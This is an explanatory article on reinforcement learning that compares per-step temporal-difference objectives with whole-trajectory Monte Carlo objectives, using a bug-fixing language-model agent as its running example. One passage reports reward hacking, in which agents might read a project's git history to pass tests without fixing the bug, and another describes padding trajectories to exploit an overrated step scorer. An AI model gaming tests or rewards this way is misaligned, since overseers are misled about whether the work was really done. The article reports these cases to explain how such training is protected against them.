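# Why per-step consistency objectives can be less stable than whole-trajectory objectives

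## Two ways to train on a sequence of steps

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical reward instead of worked examples. Many tasks require a long series of decisions, and the reward that matters often comes only at the end, such as when a game is over or a finished program is run. A designer can turn that late reward into a training signal for the earlier steps in two broad ways. A per-step consistency objective is a loss (a number to minimise during training) that penalises disagreement between the learner's own estimates at neighbouring steps. A whole-trajectory objective computes one loss or one reward from the complete sequence of steps and its final result.

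Whether per-step consistency objectives are less stable than whole-trajectory objectives depends on the setting and on what "stable" means. Per-step objectives have a reputation for being less stable, and in some settings they are. But a signal computed from a whole trajectory varies widely from one attempt to the next, and reducing that variation is one of the main reasons to train step by step.

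### One bug, a hundred steps

Suppose an agent, here a language model with access to a computer, takes 100 steps to fix a bug in a software project. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training runs, describes the usual arrangement. The agent issues a shell command inside a sealed container, sees the output, and repeats this until it submits its change. The project's tests then decide the reward. A hundred steps is a realistic length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how such training divides up credit, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where runs averaged about 64 turns.

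The *state* at any step consists of the current files and the record of what the agent has read and tried. An *action* is one command. The *policy*, here the language model, gives each possible action a probability in each state. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, from bug report to submitted change, and the *horizon* is its length in steps, here 100.

The *reward* is the number an agent receives after an action, and the *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent has up to 150 turns to fix a bug, and receives a reward of 1 if its final change passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Every earlier action has a reward of 0, so the return from every step equals the final reward.

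A *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent keeps following its current policy. When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected return is the probability of success, which might be 0.3 when the agent has only read the bug report and 0.7 once it has found the faulty line. These probabilities are unknown, so a learned model called the *critic* estimates them. V(s) denotes the critic's estimate at state s.

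There are two basic ways to train the critic. One is to wait until the tests have run, then move every estimate along the trajectory towards the return that followed, called the *Monte Carlo return*. The other is to wait for a single step, then move V(s_t) towards the next reward plus V(s_{t+1}), the critic's own estimate one step later. Using a later estimate as the target for an earlier one is called *bootstrapping*. When the agent finds the faulty line and the estimate jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, bootstrapping raises the earlier estimate before anyone knows whether the fix will work.

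It also matters which policy produced the trajectories the critic learns from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes *on-policy* methods, which evaluate and improve the same policy that generates the data, from *off-policy* methods, which learn about one policy from the behaviour of another. For example, logs from last month's version of the bug-fixing agent are off-policy data for this month's version.

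*Bias* is systematic error in a training signal, and *variance* is its random scatter from sample to sample. On on-policy data, the Monte Carlo return is unbiased because it is a sample of exactly the quantity the critic should predict. The bootstrapped target is generally biased because it inherits any error in V(s_{t+1}). However, it usually has lower variance, which *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) attributes to replacing one random outcome with an estimate of the average outcome. Some methods compromise between the two. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that one of them, TD(λ), moves from one-step bootstrapping to Monte Carlo as λ increases from 0 to 1.

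### Why the residuals telescope

A correct value function obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, derive it from the definition of the return: the value of a state must equal the reward expected on the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows. (Many systems also discount, which means they shrink a reward by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. The formulas here leave discounting out.) The amount by which the critic violates the condition on one observed step is the *residual*:

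δ_t = r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A positive residual δ_t means the step went better than the critic predicted. The simplest per-step consistency objective is the average of δ_t² over all steps.

Now add up the residuals along a trajectory of H steps. Each estimate in the middle turns up twice, once with a plus sign as the later state and once with a minus sign as the earlier one, and so drops out. The finished task has a value of zero. What remains is

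δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_{H−1} = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H) − V(s_0)

or in words, the observed return minus the first estimate.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a commute in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. A driver leaving the office expects to be home in 30 minutes. Rain raises the forecast for the whole trip to 40. The highway is clear, so the forecast drops to 35, but a slow truck then raises it back to 40. When the driver reaches their own street, the forecast is 43, which is also the actual time. The revisions are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They sum to 13, the difference between the actual time and the first forecast. According to the chapter, this identity is exact only while V stays fixed during the trajectory. If the critic updates after every step, the identity holds approximately, provided the updates are small.

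### A hundred residuals of 0.1

A success probability can't be wrong by more than 1, which limits the size of the errors an example can show, so in this example the critic predicts time instead, as the driver did. Each of the agent's 100 commands takes one minute, the true total is 100 minutes, and nothing is random. Suppose every residual has a size of 0.1 minutes. The mean squared step error is then 0.01 whatever the signs of the residuals, but the error in the first estimate depends almost entirely on those signs.

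| Signs of the 100 residuals | Mean squared step error | Error in the first estimate | That error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| Random | 0.01 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Alternating | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

If all 100 residuals are +0.1 minutes, they add up to 10, and the critic predicts 90 minutes for a job that takes 100. The error at any later state is the sum of the residuals still to come, so it shrinks towards the end, and checking the critic there would reveal little error. If the signs are random, most of the residuals cancel, and the typical remaining error grows with the square root of the number of steps, which here gives 0.1 × √100 = 1 minute. If the signs alternate, the residuals cancel in pairs, and no estimate is off by more than 0.1 minutes.

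The last column is what a whole-trajectory objective on the first estimate would measure. It squares the sum of the residuals, where the per-step objective averages their squares, and the difference lies in the cross products, the terms in which one step's residual multiplies another's. The 100 squares add up to 1 in every row. The cross products contribute 99 when the signs agree, −1 when they alternate, and roughly nothing on average when they are random. A per-step loss leaves those terms out, so a reading of 0.01 is compatible with all three rows. (The balance losses of GFlowNets, a family of generative models, raise the same issue with probability flow in place of value.)

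In a fourth case, the critic's estimates are exactly one minute too high at every state before the end. Neighbouring estimates then agree with each other, so 99 of the residuals are zero. The last residual, which compares the final estimate with the known end of the task, is −1. The mean of the squares is 1/100, again 0.01.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) treats a critic's residuals as zero-mean random noise that is only weakly correlated between steps. This gives a typical error of √(H × loss) at the start of the sequence. For 100 steps and a loss of 0.01, the error is 1, as in the middle row of the table. The telescoping sum holds without this noise model, but the square root depends on it. If the residuals are biased in one direction, the error grows in proportion to the horizon instead.

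Discounting limits how large the value error can be for a given residual, but the residual still doesn't determine its size. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that with γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error (the residual averaged over chance) of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The range is wide because the Bellman error depends on the difference between neighbouring estimates, so when both are too high by similar amounts, their errors largely cancel.

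Bootstrapping can also spread an error beyond the states where it began. A neural network tends to smooth over sharp boundaries, such as a wall between a high-reward area and a low-reward one, so it estimates the values of states beside the wall inaccurately. In an example from *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019), the error stays next to the wall under Monte Carlo training, but bootstrapping spreads it far into the low-reward side.

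### What waiting for the result costs

That example was deterministic, which makes whole-trajectory objectives look better than they are. Real tools fail at random, and a language model samples its commands. With this randomness, even a perfect critic has non-zero residuals, because each one reflects new information that the critic could not have predicted. The driver's slow truck, for example, may have been bad luck. The observed return minus V(s_0) then combines the critic's error with the luck of that one attempt.

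Chance can put a Monte Carlo target far from the true value. Suppose the agent's true chance of fixing the bug is 0.3 and the critic's estimate is exactly 0.3. Any single attempt still returns 0 or 1, so the target is off by 0.3 or 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. Reducing that to 0.05 for this one starting state takes an average over more than 80 attempts, or over 8,000 commands.

Bootstrapping can do better than Monte Carlo because trajectories overlap. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a driver's office moves to a new building, but the driver still joins the highway at the same place. A bootstrapping learner can use its existing estimates from the highway onwards on the first day, while a Monte Carlo learner has to relearn that part of the drive from new trips. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) proves that temporal-difference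 (TD) learning, the standard form of bootstrapping, is never worse than Monte Carlo at estimating the value of a state in the limit of large data. When comparing two states, TD's error scales with how long trajectories from the two take to cross, while Monte Carlo's scales with the full horizon. These results favour per-step training, but a limit theorem about estimation does not guarantee that a large neural network will train well.

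Whole-trajectory training can also break down without a critic. Early in the *SWE-Master* runs, agents sometimes kept writing and rerunning tests without submitting. About 20% of trajectories hit a budget limit and scored 0, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The developers tested the unsubmitted work and found that about 24% of the cut-off runs had fixed the bug. Forcing a submission at the limit, and giving half credit if it was correct, stopped the collapse.

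### Five meanings of instability

People use the word for at least five different troubles, and evidence about one of them often says little about the rest.

The most literal form of instability is divergence, where the critic's parameters grow without limit and its estimates become useless. Bootstrapping makes this possible because the targets depend on the same parameters being trained, so an update that raises one estimate can also raise that estimate's target. Monte Carlo returns from a fixed set of trajectories do not change during training.

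Noisy gradients are a separate problem. A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, and the learner estimates it from a sample of trajectories. If the estimates vary enough between samples, successive updates pull in different directions and progress stalls. This is mainly a criticism of whole-trajectory signals. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training tool-using agents, applies this criticism to outcome rewards when trajectories reach tens or hundreds of tool calls.

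Error can also grow with the horizon, as in the table above, even when nothing diverges and the gradients aren't noisy. Training can converge to a small loss and still leave the estimate at the first step wrong. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, blame this kind of accumulation for the failure of several methods to master long tasks, even with up to one billion recorded transitions.

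Credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused the final result, may also be slow for the early steps. If the critic starts with every estimate at zero and a reward appears only at the end, the first successful bug fix changes only the estimate just before the end. As Xu and colleagues point out, a one-step target carries value back by only one transition per update, so it takes many updates to reach the first of 100 commands. A final result applied to the whole trajectory reaches that command at once, but it affects all the others equally. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

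Finally, the policy may learn to raise the measured reward without doing better work, which is called *reward hacking*. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game. They recommend rewarding only the final result, which helps with chess but is less reliable for software. *SWE-Master* blocks the commands `git log` and `git show`, which display a project's history, because the history may reveal the solution and let the agent pass the tests without solving the problem itself.

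### Step rewards are a different thing

A process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores each step of a solution, differs from the per-step objectives above, although both produce one number per step. The PRM's score is a step reward, which is a judgement by a person, a rule or a model of whether a command was a good one. This reward enters the formula for the residual as r, not as V. A consistency objective includes no such judgement and only compares the critic's estimates with each other and with the observed rewards.

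Suppose a PRM overrates every command by 0.1. These errors add up to 10 points of unearned reward over 100 commands and 20 over 200. Neighbouring terms don't cancel any of it, so the agent can get more reward by padding the trajectory with harmless commands.

Step rewards can be designed to cancel. Tao and colleagues use a frozen language model to estimate the probability of the known correct answer after each tool call, convert that probability into a value, and reward the call with the change in value. These rewards telescope, so their sum depends only on the first and last values, and a redundant call gets no reward. The cancellation is exact only in the simplest version. In training, they deliberately give up some of it by spreading credit over several calls and mixing in the final result, because a search often becomes useful only when the agent opens a page a call or two later.

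An ordinary PRM has no such structure. Tao and colleagues note that its scores may drift away from the correctness of the final answer, and Zhang treats both PRMs and critics as proxies until someone calibrates them against what happens when the agent continues from a given step or does something else. When training on PRM scores goes wrong, errors in the scorer and a policy that has learned to exploit them are therefore more likely causes than accumulated residuals.

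## Temporal-difference learning and its first failures, 1988 to 2000

Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) made the original case for training predictions one step at a time. In his example, a forecaster estimates each day the chance that it will rain on Saturday, giving 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects the whole week's forecasts against what happened. Sutton's method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. This spreads the computation over the week and avoids storing every day's data until Saturday. More surprisingly, Sutton also claimed that his method produces more accurate forecasts.

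A prediction can be a better learning target than the actual result, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. Suppose long experience shows that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that waits for the result treats the new position as a winning one, while a learner that uses the next prediction treats it as a probable loss. The second judgement is better because the win came from luck after the bad position, and the estimate for that position already averages over such luck across many games.

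Sutton also pointed out that this argument fails if the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new one. In that case, the next prediction is a misleading target and the actual result is a good one.

The simplest version of the method, TD(0), makes this change after each step:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α [r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

The bracket contains the residual, now with the discount factor γ, and the learning rate α sets how much of it each update corrects. Monte Carlo training uses the same rule with the observed return in place of r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}).

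Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 used the idea of temporal-difference learning before the theory existed, and had the same trouble with it. The program adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, but nothing tied the evaluation of the last position to who had won. A function that rates every position the same is perfectly consistent in this sense, yet useless for playing checkers. Samuel added a fixed term for the difference in pieces, which made useless solutions less likely but did not rule them out. During long stretches of self-play the program sometimes got worse, and Samuel found that resetting its largest weight to zero would get it improving again. TD(0) ties the final evaluation to the result by using the real outcome as the target at the end of the trajectory. In a game with no intermediate rewards, the residual at that last step is the only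 one that contains any information about winning.

### Ten random walks

Sutton tested the accuracy claim on a simple random walk. Seven positions, A to G, lie in a row. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves one position left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. Ending at G counts as 1 and ending at A counts as 0. The learner estimates the probability of ending at G from each of the five inner positions, B to F. The correct values are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

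Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and trained on them with seven settings of λ, from 0 (TD(0)) to 1 (waiting for the outcome). In one experiment, the learner repeated each set of 10 walks until its estimates settled. TD(0) had the lowest average error and λ = 1 the highest. The original paper printed the wrong graph for this result. In the corrected graph, published as an *Erratum*, the errors lie between 0.19 and 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01, so TD(0)'s advantage is clear but not enormous.

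The other experiment allowed only one pass through each training set. Waiting for the outcome was again the worst choice, even when each method used its best learning rate. This time the best λ was about 0.3 rather than 0, because TD(0) passes information backwards slowly.

With repeated passes over those 10 walks, training with λ = 1 finds the estimates with the lowest possible squared error on the training data, yet all the other methods tested predicted better.

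### Eight trajectories, two answers

An example from Sutton and Barto's *Temporal-Difference Learning* shows what's going on. A learner observes eight short trajectories of an unknown process:

- One starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and ends with a reward of 0.
- Six start in B and end at once with a reward of 1.
- One starts in B and ends at once with a reward of 0.

The value of B should be 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1. The value of A is less obvious. The only trajectory through A had a return of 0, so Monte Carlo training gives A a value of 0. TD(0), repeated on the same batch until its values stop changing, gives A a value of 3/4, because the only visit to A led to B, which has a value of 3/4.

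Monte Carlo's estimate for A fits the data with no error, but TD's estimate is the better prediction if the process is *Markov*, meaning that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the process got there. In that case the seven trajectories that began in B are also evidence about A, and Monte Carlo doesn't use them to estimate A. If the true probability of a return of 1 from B is 3/4, a forecast of 0 for A has an expected squared error of 0.75 on future trajectories, while a forecast of 3/4 has an error of about 0.19.

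Sutton proved more generally that when each state has its own table entry, repeated passes of TD(0) over the data converge to the values that would be correct if the transition frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. Using those frequencies as the probabilities gives the maximum-likelihood model of the process.

If the process isn't Markov, the advantage can reverse. Suppose that in state A the bug-fixing agent has deleted a file it will need later, and that the description of the next state, B, leaves out the deletion. Monte Carlo training would eventually assign A a low value, but TD(0) would keep assigning it the average value of B, however much data it had. The statistical case for per-step training therefore depends on how complete the state description is.

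### How long credit takes to arrive

TD(0) did worse in the single-pass experiment because it learns slowly, which a table with one entry for each of N states shows most clearly. The agent always visits the states in the same order, receives a reward of 1 at the end, and starts with every estimate at zero. Under TD(0), the reward's effect moves back one state per trajectory, as it did for the bug-fixing agent, so the first state's estimate doesn't change until trajectory N, whereas Monte Carlo training changes it on trajectory 1.

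When the first state's estimate does start to move under TD(0), the change is tiny. With a learning rate of 0.1, the final state's estimate first changes by 0.1, the estimate for the state before it by 0.01, and so on back to the first state. For 100 states without discounting, TD(0) needs about 1,000 trajectories to bring the first state's estimate halfway to 1, while Monte Carlo needs 7. The example has no randomness, which favors Monte Carlo. Both methods eventually reach the correct values, so TD(0) is only slower here.

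Sutton suggested getting around this by processing a stored trajectory backwards. The learner updates the last state's estimate from the reward, then uses the new estimate to update the state before it, and so on. The reward affects the first state's estimate in a single pass, though its full value carries back only if the learning rate is 1. But the learner has to wait for the trajectory to finish, so it can no longer update as it goes.

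A more common solution is to look further ahead before bootstrapping. The *n-step return* adds up n observed rewards and only then uses an estimate:

r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

The n-step return is TD(0)'s target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n reaches the end of the trajectory. In the table of 100 states, a 10-step return carries the reward back 10 states per trajectory, so the first state's estimate does not change until the tenth trajectory.

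TD(λ) averages all the n-step returns instead of using a single n, with weight (1 − λ)λ^{n−1} on each. With λ = 0.9, the one-step return has a weight of 0.1, the two-step return 0.09, and the three-step return 0.081. (SubTB(λ), a much later GFlowNet loss, uses a similar weighting.) In Sutton's original version, each new residual corrects the latest state and all the earlier ones, by an amount that shrinks by a factor of λ, or γλ with discounting, for every step back. The final reward therefore affects every state on the first trajectory, but its effect on early states can be very small. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, a state 99 steps before the end gets about 0.00003 of the correction.

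Intermediate settings also did best when Sutton and Barto tried n-step returns on Mountain Car, a control task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Of the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, n = 4 gave the fastest early learning. The standard error grew from 0.5 steps at n = 1 to about 4 at n = 16, so longer returns also made the outcome of training less predictable.

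### Two states and one parameter

Large tasks have too many states for a table, so the critic has to compute its estimates from a limited number of shared parameters. This is called *function approximation*. Because the parameters are shared, changing one estimate also changes others, and this can make the estimates literally diverge.

Sutton and Barto's smallest example has two states and one parameter, w. The critic's value estimates are w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0. Here we assume that the second state then ends the task, also with a reward of 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is correct. Training starts at w = 10, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, and uses only the transition from the first state to the second.

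1. The second state's estimate is 20, so the target for the first is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The residual is 9.8, and w rises to 10.98.
2. The second state's estimate depends on the same parameter, so it has risen to 21.96. The residual on the same transition is now 10.76, which is larger than before.
3. Every further update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), here 1.098. After 100 updates w is about 115,000.

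A smaller learning rate slows this down but doesn't stop it. As long as γ is above 0.5, w grows without limit.

The transition out of the second state is missing from these updates. Its target is 0 and the estimate is 2w, so an update on it multiplies w by 0.6. If the learner alternates between the two transitions, each trajectory multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, and w soon approaches zero. An on-policy learner always gets this correction because it can't enter the second state without also leaving it. An off-policy learner may not, because the policy that produced the data may reach the second state and then take an action that the policy under evaluation never would, and the learner has to disregard what follows.

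Monte Carlo training doesn't need the correction. The return from the first state is 0, so each update multiplies w by 0.9, even if the learner never trains on the second state. But Monte Carlo training does need complete trajectories, either from the policy under evaluation or from another policy with some way of reweighting them, and off-policy logs may not contain complete trajectories.

### Baird's counterexample

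The two-state example uses an incomplete set of transitions, but *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) showed that a complete task can fail in the same way. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The policy being evaluated always chooses the action that leads to the seventh state. The policy that collects the data chooses that action one time in seven, which spreads the data evenly over all seven states.

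The critic has eight parameters. It estimates the value of each of the first six states as 2w_i + w_8, where w_i is used only for that state, and the value of the seventh as w_7 + 2w_8. Setting all the parameters to zero gives the correct value for every state, so the critic has more than enough capacity.

In Sutton and Barto's demonstration, w_7 starts at 10 and every other parameter at 1, so the estimates are 3 for each of the first six states and 12 for the seventh. Moving from any of the first six states to the seventh gives a residual of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, so TD(0) raises w_8. From the seventh state, the evaluated policy leads back to the same state, with a residual of 0.99 × 12 − 12 = −0.12, so TD(0) lowers w_8 slightly. With the data spread evenly, the six upward pulls on w_8 add up to about 53, while the downward pull is 0.24, doubled because w_8 counts twice in the seventh estimate.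 Raising w_8 also raises the seventh estimate, which is the target for all the others, so the parameters grow without limit.

The same divergence occurs when Sutton and Barto replace the sampled updates with exact averages over all states, so sampling noise does not cause it. It occurs at any positive learning rate. The updates converge when Sutton and Barto change only how often each state is updated, to match how often the policy under evaluation visits it.

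Fitting the targets better doesn't solve the problem either. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's variation on the two-state example, the second state usually leads back to itself and only occasionally ends the task. Each round, the learner computes the targets for both states and finds the w that fits them best, weighting the states equally. If the chance of ending is 1% and γ = 0.99, each round multiplies w by 1.18.

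Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the *deadly triad*. They argue that a designer can avoid instability by giving up any one of the three. So the per-step target is necessary for this kind of failure but isn't enough to cause it. In a 2026 survey, Rawat still calls the deadly triad "the central challenge" in the theory of reinforcement learning.

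### Why residual gradients need two samples

TD(0) moves the earlier estimate towards the target but ignores that the same parameters also determine the target, so it doesn't quite minimise the squared residual, although it appears to. Baird's *residual-gradient* method accounts for both effects by doing true gradient descent on the squared residual. In the two-state example the residual is (2γ − 1)w, so shrinking w towards zero reduces its square. Each update multiplies w by about 0.904 instead of 1.098, so w no longer diverges.

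Baird found that residual-gradient methods can learn very slowly, and proposed mixing their updates with ordinary TD updates to regain some speed. A more awkward problem arises when the next state is random. Suppose state S leads with equal probability to X, which always gives a reward of 1, or to Y, which always gives a reward of 0. The correct values are 0.5 for S, 1 for X and 0 for Y. Even with these values, the residual on leaving S is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which state follows, so its mean square is 0.25. The residual on leaving X or Y is zero.

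A learner that minimises squared residuals can reach a lower loss with wrong values than with the true ones. If it lowers the value of X to 0.75 and raises the value of Y to 0.25, the residual is 0.25 in size on both steps, and the two mean squares add up to 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the true values. Training converges to these wrong values even with a table entry for every state and unlimited data.

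The reason is that the average squared residual has two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The Bellman equation requires only that the average residual from each state be zero. Squaring a single sampled residual penalises its variance as well as its average. That variance comes from chance in the task, so the learner distorts its value estimates to reduce it.

The remedy is *double sampling*. The learner draws two independent next states from the same state, then multiplies the residual from one by the gradient of the residual from the other. Because the draws are independent, the product is on average the gradient of the square of the average residual, up to a constant factor. TD(0) needs only one sample because its update uses only the gradient of the current state's estimate, which doesn't depend on the next state.

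A learner can easily sample two continuations from the same state in a simulator, but often cannot do so in the real world. For the bug-fixing agent, it would mean saving the container after command 40, for example, and letting the agent continue twice from that point. Old logs contain only one continuation. Even with perfect double samples, the learner minimises the Bellman error, which Fujimoto and colleagues later showed can be small while the value error is large.

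### How wrong on-policy TD can be

If the data come from the policy under evaluation, the picture is much better. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied critics whose estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. For these linear critics they proved that on-policy TD(λ) converges with probability one for every λ from 0 to 1, provided the learning rate decreases on a suitable schedule and the process meets some standard conditions. They also bounded how far the result can be from the truth:

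error of TD(λ) ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best possible linear estimate

The error here is a root-mean-square average over states, with more weight on those the policy visits more often. A footnote to the theorem gives a sharper bound, credited to V. Papavassiliou. The multipliers for γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| λ | Multiplier in the theorem | Sharper multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
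| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

It is easy to read too much into the factor of 100. Both columns are worst cases, and the sharper one shows that no on-policy linear task with γ = 0.99 can come near 100. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the best possible error is zero and TD(λ) finds the right answer for any λ. The bound also covers only approximation error, which is the error that remains after unlimited data have averaged out the noise. It therefore omits the main drawback of λ = 1, which is noise in the targets. A shorter conference paper by the same two researchers, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, notes many reports since Sutton's that λ below 1 speeds up learning, and says that nobody yet fully understood why.

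The proof also shows why on-policy data matter. If each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, replacing any two sets of estimates with their expected TD targets multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. The critic must then fit these targets with its limited features. A best fit under the same weighting can't increase the distance, so every round brings the estimates closer to a fixed point. Under a different weighting, the fit can increase the distance by more than the targets reduced it, as in the two-state example.

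Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any sampling of states that differs from the policy's own, there is some task and some set of features on which TD(0) diverges. With λ = 1, the targets are returns, which don't depend on the critic, so training is ordinary gradient descent and converges under any weighting of the states. This is probably the cleanest theoretical argument for whole-trajectory targets, but it applies only to divergence.

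They also built a nonlinear critic for which TD(0) diverges even with on-policy data. They called this example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could fail in the same way.

### The best λ depends on the data

The bound for linear critics leaves out sampling noise. Singh and Dayan (1996), in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, had already calculated exactly how bias and variance change during training on small tasks where the value estimates are stored in a table. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, proved bounds that hold for any task of this kind.

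Their learner works in rounds. In each round it collects m new trajectories from every state and sets each estimate to the average of the m n-step returns. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p the largest error over all states satisfies

new error ≤ (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) × √(3 log(n/p)/m) + γ^n × old error

The first term is the variance, which grows with n because a longer return contains more random rewards. The second is the bias from bootstrapping on the old estimates, and it shrinks as n grows.

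Kearns and Singh plotted the bound for γ = 0.9, m = 3,000 and p = 0.1, starting from an error of 1. After one round it is about 0.95 for one-step returns and 0.79 for 10-step returns, because the old estimates are bad and longer returns rely on them less. It eventually settles at about 0.48 for one-step returns and 0.68 for 10-step returns, with the one-step bound becoming the lower of the two in the tenth round. The same pattern holds for λ, so it is best to start with long returns or a high λ and reduce the length or λ as the estimates improve.

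These are upper bounds, and actual errors could behave differently, so Kearns and Singh ran a simulation with five states in a ring. Two neighbouring states had rewards of +1 and −1, and the process nearly always moved one place clockwise. Averaged over 5,000 runs, the error again fell faster with longer returns but settled at a higher level. A schedule that shortened the returns over time beat every fixed length they tried.

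This advice rests on different assumptions from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound, which seems to contradict it because the bound is tightest at λ = 1 when data are unlimited. Kearns and Singh use a table, which can represent any set of values, so bootstrapping leaves no lasting approximation error. Their learner also averages the same number of trajectories in every round, much like training with a constant learning rate, so noise never disappears and continues to affect long returns. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy let the learning rate fall towards zero, which removes the noise, but they limit the critic to a fixed set of features, so a low λ can leave a larger approximation error. A critic with limited capacity and a constant learning rate has both approximation error and persistent noise, and neither bound determines which λ to use.

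## Bootstrapping with neural networks, 2013 to 2026

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved convergence for linear critics but left open how neural networks would behave. The question became practical in 2013, when Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari video games even though it combines all three parts of the deadly triad.

DQN's critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and moves each estimate towards

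r_{t+1} + γ max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)

This rule, called *Q-learning*, bootstraps after a single step. The critic is a neural network, so all states share parameters. Training is also off-policy in two ways. The maximum is the estimated value of the best-looking next action, even if the agent took a different one. And the transitions come from a replay buffer, a store of past play by older versions of the policy.

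### What a target network does

DQN works partly because of its *target network*, a second copy of the critic that supplies the estimates inside the target. The learner keeps this copy fixed for a few thousand steps at a time, then replaces it with the current critic.

A target network slows the divergence in the earlier two-state example but doesn't stop it. Without one, w grew from 10 to about 115,000 in 100 updates because every update also raised the target. If a target network holds the target at its first value, 19.8, for those 100 updates, w climbs to 19.8 and stays there until the network is refreshed. Each refresh then nearly doubles the target, first to 39.2, and w rises to match it.

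*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proved convergence for linear critics trained using a target network with a modified copying rule and a penalty on large parameters. The two-state example shows why the penalty helps. A penalty with the same weight as the squared error halves the w that best fits each target, so a refresh multiplies w by 0.99 instead of 1.98. But the penalty also pulls correct estimates towards zero.

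### How often estimates blew up on Atari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested how often the triad causes divergence in practice by running 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 Atari games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted any estimate beyond that limit as *soft divergence*.

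With plain Q-learning and no target network, 61% of runs had soft divergence. Estimates often rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100, and no run's estimates grew without bound. The rate of soft divergence depended on all three parts of the triad.

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| From one-step to ten-step returns | 94% → 21% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% |
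| From uniform replay to replay that strongly favours large residuals | 52% → 77% |

Longer returns made the biggest difference. A ten-step target passes each reward back through a tenth as many estimates as a one-step target. It also reduces the weight on the bootstrapped estimate, but only from 0.99 to 0.90, so the discount probably isn't the main reason. The result for network size surprised the researchers. They had expected larger networks to diverge less because they would behave more like lookup tables, which can't diverge in this way.

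Some of the instability comes from the maximum in the Q-learning target. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the critic's estimates scatter around 0, the largest estimate is almost always positive. The target is then too high, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. *Double Q-learning* reduces this overestimate by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. A version that evaluated the action with a network that wasn't frozen had soft divergence in 33% of runs. The two versions that took their values from a frozen target network were the most stable.

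Runs with impossible value estimates tended to score badly, although some with estimates around 1,000 did reasonably well, probably because the critic still ranked the actions correctly. The best-scoring setting used ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and no target network. These results support bootstrapping later, but they don't show that learners should wait for the whole trajectory, because ten steps is a small part of an Atari game.

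### Updates that don't help nearby states

A critic can also learn little from each update even when its estimates are sensible. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) studied *interference*, the effect of an update at one state on the loss at another. To first order, interference is the inner product of the loss gradients at the two states. If it is positive, an update at either state lowers the loss at both.

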